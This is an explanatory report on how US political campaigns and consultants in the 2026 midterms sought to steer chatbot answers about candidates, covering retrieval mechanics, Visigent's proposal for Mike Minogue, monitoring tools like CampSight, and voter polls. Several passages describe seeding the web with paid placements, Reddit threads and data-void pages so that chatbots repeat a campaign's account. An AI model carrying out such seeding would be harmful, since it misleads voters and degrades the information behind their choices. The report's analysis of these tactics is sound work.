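# How US political campaigns try to shape what AI chatbots tell voters

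## What are campaigns trying to do, and how does a chatbot form an answer about a candidate?

During the 2026 midterm elections, US political campaigns and their consultants began changing what they publish on the web to influence what AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tell voters. When a voter asks which candidate is best on housing, the chatbot's answer may favor one, and each campaign wants it to favor its own. One consultant's pitch described the goal as becoming "the recommendation inside the AI answer", according to *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, an October 2026 Reuters report that ran in The Jerusalem Post.

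Whether campaigns can shape a chatbot's answers depends on how it produces them. A chatbot is built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. The model can answer from its training alone, but most chatbots can also search the web and base their answers on the pages they find. The companies publish only part of how this works. Much of what else is known comes from researchers who asked chatbots thousands of questions and recorded the results. Those questions were mostly about products, and some tests used smaller models than the ones most voters use, so their figures apply only roughly to elections.

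This example uses an invented race for mayor of Harlow Bend, a town with one local newspaper. Ruth Kellan, who has sat on the council since 2019, is running against Dale Purvis, a builder who entered the race in August 2026. In October a resident asks a chatbot which candidate is best on housing.

### What the model already holds

Training data is the text a model learned from before release, and it stops at a certain date. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the standing instructions that the company published on 1 September, puts the end of that model's reliable knowledge at the end of June 2026. The model therefore has no information about Purvis's candidacy, though it may have a little about Kellan from council minutes and a few newspaper stories.

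What a model learned in training matters a good deal for well-known names. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days, and also asked the models, without search, which brands they would recommend. The small model behind ChatGPT in their tests named the large home-internet providers for 61–72% of questions, but little-known vendors of business software for only 2–16%. Even with search on, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user had not named, it cited no supporting page 46% of the time. A sitting governor is presumably like the large provider, and a candidate for mayor is like the little-known vendor. But how readily a model names the little-known vendors varies, and the model behind Gemini named the same ones for 60–96% of questions.

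### Whether the chatbot searches

Chatbots sometimes search the web and use the pages they find to write an answer, a step called retrieval. For *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to models from four companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. The instructions companies give their models explain some of the difference. When the researchers gave another OpenAI model, o4-mini, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478, still more than three times GPT-5.3-chat's 140.

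Those were everyday prompts, and a question about a current election is much more likely to trigger a search. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web search tool*, includes recent events and facts about people that might have changed among the cases for searching. ChatGPT may search automatically when a question "would benefit from current information", according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), error rates on news questions rose by 31 to 46 percentage points when the researchers turned search off.

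Even when a chatbot searches, it may not mention a candidate. Run for Something, a progressive group with about 400 endorsed candidates, built a tool called CampSight that monitors chatbot answers for campaigns. Its chief technology officer, Jordan Haines, said in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* that some legitimate candidates in big statewide races did not appear in answers. Haines has a tool to promote, but the observation is plausible, and a chatbot would find far less about a race like Harlow Bend's.

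### From the question to a handful of pages

The chatbot usually rewrites the voter's question before searching the web. OpenAI says ChatGPT typically turns it into one or more targeted queries. ChatGPT can use the voter's approximate location, so the voter may not need to name the town. It can also use saved memories if that feature is on. The question might become "Harlow Bend mayor candidates 2026 housing" and "Harlow Bend zoning vote", with more queries after the first results arrive.

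Chen and Koudas replayed their questions through ChatGPT's programming interface, which let them see these queries. ChatGPT wrote about four per question, kept 43% of the user's words and added the current year to 23% of the queries. For questions about large internet providers, 28% of the queries named a brand the user had not mentioned. For little-known software vendors, only 3% did, and ChatGPT instead picked up vendors' names from the first round of results. Purvis would be most vulnerable at this step, because if no page in the first round names him, the chatbot probably won't search for his housing plan.

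In conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek sent several search queries at once, while Claude sent one at a time and could adjust each new query based on the previous results.

Each search returns a ranked list of pages. In the replay, ChatGPT consulted an average of 26 pages per question and cited three, meaning that it named or linked them as sources. All 22,315 pages it cited came from its own searches. It was much more likely to cite highly ranked pages, citing 43.8% of those at the top of its lists and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20.

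Sources disagree about how closely this list resembles an ordinary page of search results. Haines told WTOP that chatbots do traditional searches and that candidates have to show up in traditional results. OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as a search engine to which those versions may send queries. But Chen and Koudas found that 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries, and 99% were missing from Bing's top 30. Half of the retrieved pages did come from websites that appeared in Google's top 50, so Haines's advice may apply to websites but not to individual pages. For example, a chatbot might draw on the Harlow Bend newspaper but use a different article from the one Google ranks first.

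Some or all of the text of the retrieved pages then goes into the model's input. According to Anthropic, in newer versions of its search tool, Claude writes and runs code that filters the results to keep only relevant material. This could reduce a long biography of Kellan to its one sentence on zoning. The order of the sources can also matter. When Chen and Koudas shuffled the same eight sources, ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of answers if it came first and 43% if it came last. Gemini's model showed no such difference.

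### Writing the answer

The model writes a reply from these passages and its training, and attaches citations. The citations don't cover everything that went into the reply. Amani and colleagues traced some claims to search results that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited, and could not trace others to any page.

Whether a chatbot mentions an obscure name depends heavily on what other people have published. In the software market, when ChatGPT cited a third-party page that named a vendor, the odds that its answer also named that vendor were roughly 40 times higher. For the large internet providers, the odds were about four times higher. If the same pattern holds for candidates, a voter guide in the local paper could do more for Purvis than a lot of coverage would do for a governor.

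The company also shapes the reply through a system prompt, a set of instructions it places before every conversation. Anthropic's tells Claude to be cautious about sharing personal opinions on contested political topics, and allows it to give a fair overview of the positions instead. Following this, Claude would set out both housing plans and leave the choice to the resident. However, Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that the published text applies to some chats with web search off, and that chats with search on use unpublished versions. The programmer Simon Willison concluded in September 2026, from Claude's own description of its input, that Anthropic also adds sections about memory, web search and citations. So when a voter asks about a current race, Claude is probably following instructions that no outsider has read.

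Amani and colleagues found that the words in chatbots' search queries came partly from earlier in the conversation. A resident who complained about a rent increase ten minutes before might trigger a search for rent rules, while a neighbor who owns a home might trigger one for property taxes. The two could then get different pages and different answers.

### Where a campaign can act, and how fast

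Kellan's campaign can change pages on its own website or on others that accept its material, but it cannot edit Anthropic's instructions, a resident's chat history or the queries that a chatbot writes. Within days, changes to those pages can affect what a chatbot retrieves. They can't affect its answers through training data until a new model is trained.

OpenAI runs a separate crawler (a program that collects web pages) for each purpose. A site that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search answers must admit OAI-SearchBot, and OpenAI says a change in a site's crawler permissions takes about 24 hours to take effect in search. Search products can pick up new pages nearly as fast. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), Google indexed the more visible test pages within 48 hours, though the researchers did not treat indexing as proof of discovery and also looked for visits from AI companies'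 crawlers. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published posts about a concept they had made up. Eight of ten AI search products cited the posts within a week, with delays from 24 hours to more than five days.

A made-up concept is close to the fastest case possible because it has no competing pages. Researchers call a subject with so little reliable text a data void, and whoever publishes on it first can supply the answer. The housing debate in Harlow Bend is rather like this, unlike a Senate race with thousands of news stories.

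Chatbots can be slow to pick up corrections to an existing page. In tests for *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI's service fetched the new version of a changed page but still answered from the old one in about 60% of follow-up questions. Most likely, it answers from a stored copy, and the fetch updates that copy for the next question. If Kellan fixes a wrong figure on her website, the first person to ask may still get the error. Chatbots also don't always use the newest page. In *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), the median cited page was 5.1 months old for Claude and 8.0 months for ChatGPT, so a page that a campaign published in the spring can still affect answers in October.

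Campaign material reaches a chatbot's answers much more slowly through training than through retrieval. OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, may collect a campaign page in October 2026, but the page can only affect models trained afterwards, which will come out after the vote. A campaign with weeks to go therefore has little reason to think about anything except retrieval, though a politician who expects to run again in 2028 might reasonably try to influence training too.

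### Why the same question gets different answers

An LLM draws each next piece of text from a set of probabilities, so two replies to the same question can diverge from the first sentence on. Search adds variation because the chatbot writes new queries each time. In the Chen and Koudas replay, ChatGPT's queries overlapped by 2.7% between two runs on the same day, and its cited pages by 15%. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) found more overlap when one prompt was repeated on the same day, but still only 0.32 to 0.43 on a scale where 1 means identical lists of sources. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that websites' shares of citations swung while the cited pages stayed largely the same, so changes to the pages do not explain the variation.

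*Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) measured how much the answers users see vary. It put 200 prompts that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times for each of two countries, Germany and the United States, and collected 60,000 responses over four days in July 2026. Two answers to the same prompt named a different first item 32% of the time. Questions of opinion, such as who is "best", got less stable answers than questions of fact. Switching to another chatbot changed the answer more than asking again did, and for 14 prompts one chatbot almost always put first an item that another never listed. The cause is still unknown, and even two ChatGPT answers with the same query and the same cited websites often differed.

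Haines told WTOP that chatbots drew on different sources and gave different answers when asked the same question in another language, and that Run for Something had not worked out why.

A campaign can therefore easily fool itself about whether its changes worked. If Kellan's staff ask ChatGPT the housing question on Monday, rewrite her housing page, and find her listed first when they ask again on Friday, they have learned almost nothing about the effect of the rewrite. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that when two items were close rivals for first place, eight repeats identified the more frequent winner only about half the time.

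### Search summaries, SEO and GEO

Some voters will get an AI answer without opening a chatbot, because a search engine may show an AI search summary, which is an answer written by an LLM, above its ordinary results. Google's AI Overviews are meant for searches where a summary adds something, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)*, a Google engineer describes AI Overviews as built on top of the older retrieval and ranking system, while AI Mode, Google's conversational search, runs on its own newer infrastructure. Both split a question into several parallel searches, which Google calls query fan-out. Either can use a page only if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary results.

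Campaigns have long practiced search engine optimization (SEO), which means changing web pages so that they rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means changing web content so that chatbots use it and repeat its account. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues coined the term in *GEO* (2023). They argued that search rank is no longer a good measure of visibility when a system combines several sources into one answer, and proposed measuring how much of the answer rests on each source. Rewriting pages raised their visibility by up to 40%, mostly in tests on a system that gave five Google results to GPT-3.5, a much simpler setup than today's chatbots. Political operatives also call the work answer engine optimization (AEO). The news outlet NOTUS used that name when it found, six months before the election, that few operatives were doing it.

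People disagree about how much GEO differs from SEO. Haines says the work for AI answers includes all the work for search, plus more. Google says in its guide for website owners that good SEO still applies and that many AEO and GEO "hacks" do nothing for Google Search. Google knows its own systems, but its advice covers only those, and a good rank in its ordinary results may not carry over even to its own chatbot, Gemini. In Chen and Koudas's replay, 93% of the pages that Gemini cited were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries.

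## What did the Reuters documents show, and who is selling this service?

Visigent, a company in Austin, Texas, wrote the most detailed plan of this kind that has become public. It was a PowerPoint presentation for Mike Minogue, the Republican who ran against Massachusetts governor Maura Healey in 2026. Reuters described it on 26 October, eight days before the election, in a story that The Jerusalem Post carried. The aim was to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to present Minogue as the preferred choice on key issues.

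### The plan for Minogue

Visigent proposed that the campaign create hundreds of policy pages and citations suited to chatbots, across websites that chatbots often cite. Some would be paid placements, meaning content that a campaign or its agent pays another website to publish. The presentation specifies sites with high "domain authority", a score the SEO industry uses to estimate how well a website will rank in search. Visigent would also produce material for YouTube and for Reddit, which the presentation calls "disproportionately weighted in retrieval".

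Visigent would then put political questions to the major chatbots, compare the answers with Minogue's platform, and keep changing the content until the answers matched it. Since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, a consultant who stops at the first good match may be seeing the result of chance rather than the revised content.

All of this was a proposal. Reuters did not report that Minogue's campaign acted on it, as EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) points out. The campaign did not return Reuters's calls and emails, and appears not to have commented since. Thomas Howell, Visigent's chief executive, said the company had six political campaigns among its clients but would not name them. He presented the service as a precaution, saying that a candidate who doesn't publish the right information can't know "what the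 AI engines are going to grab onto". That worry is fair for someone like Dale Purvis in Harlow Bend, but less convincing for a candidate for governor, whom newspapers cover all year.

Healey won with 62% of the vote (Ruiz-Macias, 2026, *Healey, Markey Cruise to Reelection in Massachusetts Midterms*). The Associated Press called the race one minute after the polls closed, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *With decisive win* (2026). The result is almost no evidence about how well Visigent's methods work, even if Minogue did buy them, because other factors also affected the race. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that week, and Minogue's running mate had dropped out in mid-October. Minogue also raised $16 million to Healey's $5.1 million, which gave him plenty of other ways to reach voters.

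### What the fees reward

Reuters reported that this work costs from hundreds of dollars a month for a small monitoring job to tens of thousands for consulting and media buying. The detailed prices below are Reuters's, as relayed by the Chinese news site Guancha in *为成“首选”，美政治候选人为AI模型精心设计竞选信息* (尧, 2026). EconoTimes gives the same figures for Visigent's political work.

| Seller | What the client gets | Price |
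|---|---|---|
| Visigent | Software | $134 a month |
| Visigent | Editorial, design and development work for larger clients | Up to $9,000 a month |
| Visigent | Political consulting | From $5,000 a month |
| Visigent | Political consulting with paid media, placements or influencers | Up to $50,000 a month |
| Visigent | Success fee for a "category win" | Up to $200,000 |
| CampSight | Monitoring and advice for smaller races | $9 to $250 a month |
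| CampSight | State and federal races, with a dedicated strategist | Custom |

These sums are small for a campaign as rich as Minogue's. The top success fee would have been about 1.25% of the money he raised. Some of the $50,000 a month would presumably go to the websites and influencers rather than to Visigent. Howell expects prices to rise as the 2028 presidential election approaches.

According to Reuters, strategists tie their fees to "AI recommendation share", a measure of how often chatbots include a candidate in their answers. Despite the name, a chatbot can mention a candidate without recommending them. In May a reporter for NOTUS told Claude "I care about affordability" and asked which candidate cared most about it. Claude wrote more about California governor Gavin Newsom than about anyone else, but much of that was about homelessness and the state's high cost of living. The answer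 would still count in Newsom's favor under a simple count of mentions.

The share of answers that name a candidate also depends on the questions. Suppose Ruth Kellan's consultant puts 50 questions to four chatbots and finds her name in 90 of the 200 answers, or 45%. The consultant then replaces ten typical questions with ten that already contain her name, such as "What has Ruth Kellan done about rents?" Her name will appear in all 40 answers to those. If she still appears in 45% of the other 160, her total is 112 out of 200, or 56%, an increase of 11 points without any change in the chatbots.

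A "category win" presumably means that chatbots name the candidate more than any rival on some issue, such as taxes. If so, the seller has an incentive to pick issues with little competing material, even if few voters ask about them. In a two-person race, a chatbot asked to compare the candidates will normally name both, so each could appear in close to 100% of answers before the seller does any work.

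The measure does not reflect whether an answer is accurate or whether a voter sees it. A commercial brand can at least compare its mentions with its sales, but a campaign gets only one result, on election day, after it has paid most of the bills. A careful campaign would therefore agree on the questions, chatbots and measurement dates before signing, and have someone other than the seller take the measurements.

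### From no playbook to a price list

Six months earlier there was hardly a market for this service. NOTUS interviewed more than a dozen strategists for its May story, and many operatives in both parties admitted privately that they had given LLMs little thought. "Nobody has written that playbook yet on the LLM stuff," said Pat Dennis, president of the liberal group American Bridge 21st Century. A Republican operative compared the situation to a space race in which nobody had launched a rocket.

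American Bridge, which collects damaging material about the other side's candidates, had already begun publishing its files on Republicans in 2025 in a form that chatbots can easily find and search. This differs from the service Visigent offered Minogue because it aims to change chatbots' answers about the opponent. American Bridge relies on donations rather than fees from candidates, but it also benefits from the belief that chatbots matter. Few voters will read a long research file, so the file looks like a better use of donors' money if a chatbot might repeat its contents to thousands of people.

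By May, the two chief analytics officers of Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign had also built Caucus AI, which records what ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok tell people about candidates and which sources the chatbots use. By July it was following every candidate for the Senate, the House and governor, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026). Caucus AI found that three chatbots all repeated "Fish. Family. Freedom.", the slogan of Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Alaska. It could not explain why they repeated that slogan but not others, and Meg Schwenzfeier, one of the founders, said there was "still a lot we don't understand".

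That is more candid than most sales talk, but Caucus AI also has a commercial interest. It publishes estimates of how many voters get election information from AI, and higher estimates make its tracking look more necessary. It also reported that text newly published on Wikipedia reached a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes, and warned that candidates could use this route with nobody on the other side monitoring it, which is the kind of service Caucus AI sells. Its data have still been useful to others. Duncan and Schaul (2026) report in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that Caucus AI's founders discovered that Ballotpedia, the long-established election encyclopedia, had been blocking ChatGPT. Ballotpedia blamed faulty security settings and lifted the block in October.

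### CampSight and its customers

Run for Something's political arm launched CampSight in June after nearly a year of work. The software opens chatbots in real browser sessions, as a voter would, asks them questions and compiles the replies. It can pose as different kinds of voters. Amanda Litman, a cofounder of Run for Something, told NOTUS that a single mother who cares about child care might get a different answer than a retiree who cares about Social Security would. CampSight then recommends changes, which Litman says the candidates should review themselves.

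Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic candidate for Missouri's legislature, was one of CampSight's first users. Its report rated his website and his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia as weak, and suggested clearer wording for his policy pages, extra code to help search engines, and threads on Reddit. Lloyd published a question-and-answer page about himself. The New York Times reports that a chatbot first recommended his primary opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses, but favored Lloyd after his changes. The newspaper describes one answer before the changes and one after, so ordinary variation in the chatbot's answers could explain the switch. Lloyd also told NOTUS that his social media audience had "blown up" since he began using CampSight, but that growth is harder to connect with chatbots.

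A candidate near Denver who was running for the board of the regional transit district got help because chatbots were telling people that the office wasn't real. Jordan Haines of Run for Something told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the candidate arranged Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race. This is the most persuasive of CampSight's stories, because voters had been getting a plainly wrong answer and the fix helped everyone on the ballot.

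Run for Something makes a much larger claim about Tom Steyer, who spent more than $200 million of his own money on California's primary for governor and finished third. In a case study it shared with NOTUS, chatbots ranked Steyer sixth on working-class affordability, the cost of living and education funding, often citing Reddit threads alongside established newsrooms. NOTUS, following the case study, called these answers a contributing factor in his defeat. The rankings alone can't establish that, because voters placed Steyer higher than the chatbots did, and the rankings and the vote may both have reflected the same news coverage and complaints.

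Run for Something wants its candidates to win, and it earns little from the smallest campaigns, which pay $9 a month. But it also charges custom prices for bigger races and stands to gain a reputation for spotting the issue early. Haines told Marketplace in October that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. Haines had been more modest in July, telling The New York Times that everyone was "just grasping for some sort of tool" to inspect the chatbots' answers and ideally influence them. In the same story, Beth Simone Noveck, a Northeastern University professor who studies AI and democracy, said that even people who master some of the techniques would find the process very hard to control.

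Haines told Reuters that when the project began in the summer of 2025, the team saw Reddit comments turn up in chatbots' answers the next day and feared what that might allow. By October 2026, according to 尧's account of the interview, Haines thought this fear had not come true, because LLMs had become fairly good at distinguishing credible information from the rest. Both statements can be right if "control" means that a candidate can fill in missing facts, but they are hard to reconcile if it means that a candidate can choose the answer.

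Demand seems real. In June, CampSight had a waiting list of more than 60 campaigns and organizations, not counting the candidates Run for Something planned to endorse. By late October, Litman said, dozens of campaigns were using it and more than 300 candidates and organizations were waiting.

### Consultants, and people who charge nothing

Established consultancies have added this work to their existing services. Dewey Digital, part of the Washington public-affairs firm Dewey Square Group, audits clients' websites to see how easily chatbots' crawlers can read them. Tim Chambers, who runs it, said that clients were thinking about rebuilding their sites "for machines as much as for humans". In February Dewey published research finding that far-right websites, and those with very low factual standards, were easier for AI tools to read than center-left or highly factual ones. The result is worrying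 if it is right, but Dewey has a commercial interest in it because it could encourage clients to buy audits.

By October, a campaign could choose among several products at published prices, but most were still buying something simple. Schwenzfeier told Reuters, in the text that The Jerusalem Post ran, that candidates had focused in 2026 on getting their own websites into chatbots' results. Minogue's hundreds of pages and paid placements would have gone far beyond that. Joe Bonilla, whose New York firm Relentless Awareness has worked for political candidates, expects such work to be "ubiquitous by the 2028 cycle". Schwenzfeier expects voters' use of chatbots to rise by then too. They may well be right, but most of the people forecasting growth would earn money from it.

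Campaigns also face competition from outside politics. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former Google employee, used AI agents to build the Ballot Brief, a website of candidate profiles meant for both chatbots and people. The Washington Post asked six companies' chatbots for a voter guide for an address in each of about 3,100 counties. Duncan and Schaul report that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The chatbots cited the site this often even though Ezrick's operation is tiny and the site has made errors, such as crediting a senator with supporting a bill that passed before he took office.

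The episode is relevant to anyone considering a large monthly fee, because one small website can reach many chatbot answers cheaply, at least when better sources are missing or have blocked the chatbots. But the gains may not last. After the Post showed OpenAI its results, ChatGPT's figure for the Ballot Brief fell to 4% in a second round of tests. Placements that a campaign had bought on a site like this could have lost most of their value within weeks, just before the vote.

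### Democrats and Republicans

Nearly all the organizations that talk openly about this work are on the Democratic side. Run for Something and American Bridge are progressive groups, and Caucus AI's founders worked for Harris. When CampSight came out, NOTUS looked at right-leaning organizations' AI tools and found none that worked the same way. Litman said she knew of nobody on the right doing anything like it. The Republican National Committee and the party's House campaign committee did not answer when NOTUS asked whether they helped campaigns track or influence chatbots.

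That makes the Republican effort look smaller than it may be. In May, Democrats were complaining that their party was slower than Republicans to adopt AI tools in general, although Republicans told NOTUS they weren't sure their lead extended to chatbots. Joanna Rodriguez, a spokesperson for the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, said that any campaign organization ignoring LLMs was "at risk of falling behind", but the story doesn't describe any work by the committee. By September, the right-leaning Center for Campaign Innovation had published a study of 3,816 chatbot answers about congressional candidates, so at least some people on that side were examining the problem closely.

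The Minogue presentation, the most ambitious plan known from either party, was for a Republican, and the public learned of it only because Reuters saw the documents. A consultant working privately for one candidate has good reasons to avoid reporters, unlike a progressive group selling subscriptions, which benefits from publicity. Some of the operatives who spoke to NOTUS suspected that other organizations were already quietly trying to influence chatbots. Howell has not said which party Visigent's six campaigns belong to.

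## How many voters ask chatbots about candidates?

In mid-October 2026, about three weeks before the midterms, 8% of US adults were using chatbots to find information about the elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports this figure from a survey of 5,273 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. Other polls over the preceding 13 months gave figures from 4% to 47%. Much of that spread comes from polls asking about different things, such as asking ChatGPT about inflation or planning to look up a candidate.

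### The surveys side by side

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports late September results from AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC counted people who had used AI for the election together with people who only planned to.

Two other polls covered likely voters. *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) describes one commissioned by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, whose members sell services to campaigns. *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports the other, which the Rainey Center, a policy organization, ran with the writer of Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and elections.

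Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) gives the results of two questions the company added to a poll of registered voters by the firm Change Research. The survey company Verasight asked about politics in general, first for its *Few Americans use large language models to get political information* and six months later for its *Views on AI in elections* (2026).

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What it counted | Share |
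|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 22–29 September 2025 | 1,000 adults | Use LLMs, however rarely, to inform themselves about politics | 47% |
| Verasight | 6–16 March 2026 | 1,000 adults | Gave any answer except "never" when asked why they use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% |
| Change Research for Caucus AI | 5–10 May 2026 | 1,892 registered voters | Very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about 2026 candidates | 15% |
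| Rainey Center, in Anchor Change | May 2026 | 1,010 likely voters | Have ever used AI to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter | 9% |
| Consultants' foundation, in Greenwood | 14–22 September 2026 | 1,568 likely voters | Turned to an AI tool for election information in the past month | 4% |
| Same poll | | | Did so at any time in this election cycle | 11% |
| Same poll | | | Have ever done so | About 20% |
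| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Have used or plan to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue | 21% |
| Same poll | | | Have used or plan to use AI to decide whom to vote for | 10% |
| Pew, in Van Green | 12–18 October 2026 | 5,273 adults | Are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |

News stories about the consultants' poll also mention a different "one in five". According to EconoTimes, one in five likely voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, whereas Greenwood's figure is for people who have ever used it for election information. The figures may come from two questions with similar answers, but a reader who sees only "one in five" could easily mistake planned use for past use.

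### Why the figures differ

AP-NORC's 21% and Pew's 8% are the most useful figures to compare, because the two polls took place within three weeks of each other and both surveyed adults through probability panels, whose members are picked at random instead of volunteering. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the wording. AP-NORC's figure includes people who planned to look up a candidate but may never have done so. AP-NORC also asked about "AI", which some people may have thought included Google's summaries, while Pew asked about chatbots.

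In the consultants' poll, 11% had used AI for election information during the cycle, and about 20% planned to research a race with it. This is the same gap within a single sample, if the poll's two "one in five" figures are separate. Some of those who planned to use AI may have done so in the last days before voting, when many people first look at the smaller races on their ballot.

Using chatbots to learn about candidates is also much more common than asking for help choosing one. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a story on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, breaks down what the 8% were looking for. Candidates' positions came first at 76%, followed by checks on things people had heard or read (71%) and candidates' lives and careers (65%). Only 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and some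 of them may have wanted advice on comparing candidates rather than a name. The breakdown is based on 427 people and has a margin of error of 5.7 points.

Verasight's figures are the hardest to reconcile with the rest. "Politics" covers far more than candidates, and the most common reasons people gave in March were fact-checking (24%) and learning about a current issue (23%). Verasight asked people why they used chatbots and listed "never" as one of the answers, which may have led some of them to claim a use. But the Rainey Center also asked about learning about politics, two months later, and got 9%. The share of people who have ever used a chatbot this way couldn't have fallen that far in two months, so the difference doesn't reflect a real decline. Likely voters are older than adults in general, which would explain part of the gap, but hardly a fivefold difference.

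How pollsters find respondents also affects the results, in ways that are hard to predict. Change Research recruited people through online ads and text messages, and everyone answered online. Its figure of 15% is lower than AP-NORC's, though one would expect such a sample to contain too many chatbot users. Pew interviewed 236 people by phone, which helps it reach those who are rarely online, but its cumulative response rate, which counts everyone who declined to join the panel or dropped out, was only 3%. Weighting can correct for age or education, but it can't fully correct for whatever makes a person willing to answer surveys for years.

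An exit poll could have shown how many of the people who planned to use chatbots did so, but none appears to have reported on chatbot use by early December. *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (Matsa, 2026) draws on a Pew survey taken after the vote, but it covers how people learned who had won. Pew's October figure is therefore the best available estimate of actual use. It equals about 21 million of the country's roughly 270 million adults.

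In a small race, the same percentage means very few people. If 5,000 people vote in Harlow Bend and 8% of them ask a chatbot about the elections, that is 400 people, some of whom will ask only about the governor or the Senate. At Visigent's lowest consulting price of $5,000 a month, Ruth Kellan would pay $12.50 a month for each of the 400. A $9 subscription to CampSight is much easier to justify.

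### Who asks

Use varies most clearly by age. In Pew's survey, 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of those 50 and over. That difference is roughly in line with the groups' overall chatbot use. Caucus AI found that 21% of voters under 35 were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. Younger people vote less, especially in midterms, so the share using chatbots for election information may be somewhat lower among people who cast a ballot than among all adults.

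Voters of color were more likely than white voters to plan to use a chatbot (21% to 12%), and men were slightly more likely than women (17% to 13%). The share differed little by party, at 15% of those who intended to vote for a Democrat for Congress and 17% of those who intended to vote for a Republican.

Only 9% of voters who had not decided which party to support for Congress expected to use a chatbot. These are the people campaigns most want to reach. They were also less likely than partisans to expect to use any of the other sources in the poll, such as news articles and candidates' websites, so the result may have more to do with their interest in politics than with AI. Among independents, 68% said they were very unlikely to use a chatbot, compared with 60% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

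Caucus AI nevertheless concludes that chatbot answers could decide close races, partly because young and nonwhite voters have been among the most persuadable in recent elections. The argument has some merit because a few hundred votes can settle an election. But Caucus AI's business depends on campaigns believing it, and the company's own figure for undecided voters is evidence against it. Voters who plan to consult a chatbot also won't necessarily change their votes because of its answer.

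The question about Congress misses voters who have chosen a party but are undecided in other races. A committed Democrat may not know whom to support in a primary, or for mayor in a town where candidates run without party labels. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they relied on chatbots for such races, which are lower on the ballot and get little news coverage. None of the surveys reports how use differs between a Senate race and one for a transit board. If NPR's interviews are typical, chatbots matter more in small races than the national percentages suggest. Those are also the races in which a campaign's own pages face the least competition.

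### How far people trust the answers

Most Americans are wary of political information from AI. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a July and August poll of 1,036 adults, only 9% had high confidence in the accuracy of what they get from "AI, chatbots, or search results", and 49% had little or none. The question grouped chatbots with ordinary search results, so it can't show which of them people distrust. In the consultants' poll, just 1% of likely voters named AI tools as their most credible source on elections.

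People object more strongly when AI helps with the choice itself. In Verasight's March survey, 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help decide whom to vote for. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 adult citizens, 73% opposed AI tools recommending how people should vote. Still, far more people told Verasight they would be comfortable with such help (37%) than have sought it, so the practice has room to grow. Comfort was much higher among adults aged 30 to 49 (48%) than among those 65 and over (22%).

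Caucus AI asked voters whether AI tools or the candidates themselves give more accurate information about political candidates. 36% chose the candidates, 14% chose AI, 14% rated the two equally, and 36% said neither was accurate. About half of Black voters rated AI at least as accurate as the candidates. The two sources partly overlap when a campaign uses GEO, because a chatbot that retrieves Kellan's housing page is passing on information from the candidate. A voter who distrusts politicians might accept her account more readily from a chatbot.

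People who use these tools trust them more than other people do. In the Rainey Center poll, 59% of those who used AI for political information said they trusted what they got. If this group is the 9% who had ever used it, it includes only about 90 people, and the true figure could be ten points higher or lower. But Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* that 57% of people who get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes.

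### Answers that voters didn't ask for

Many more people may see AI-written election information through search engines than through chatbots. In Caucus AI's poll, 62% of registered voters expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, about four times as many as expected to use a chatbot. Some of these searchers will see an AI summary, but Caucus AI says it is unclear what proportion of political searches will produce one, so 62% is an upper limit on the share of voters who will see AI summaries this way.

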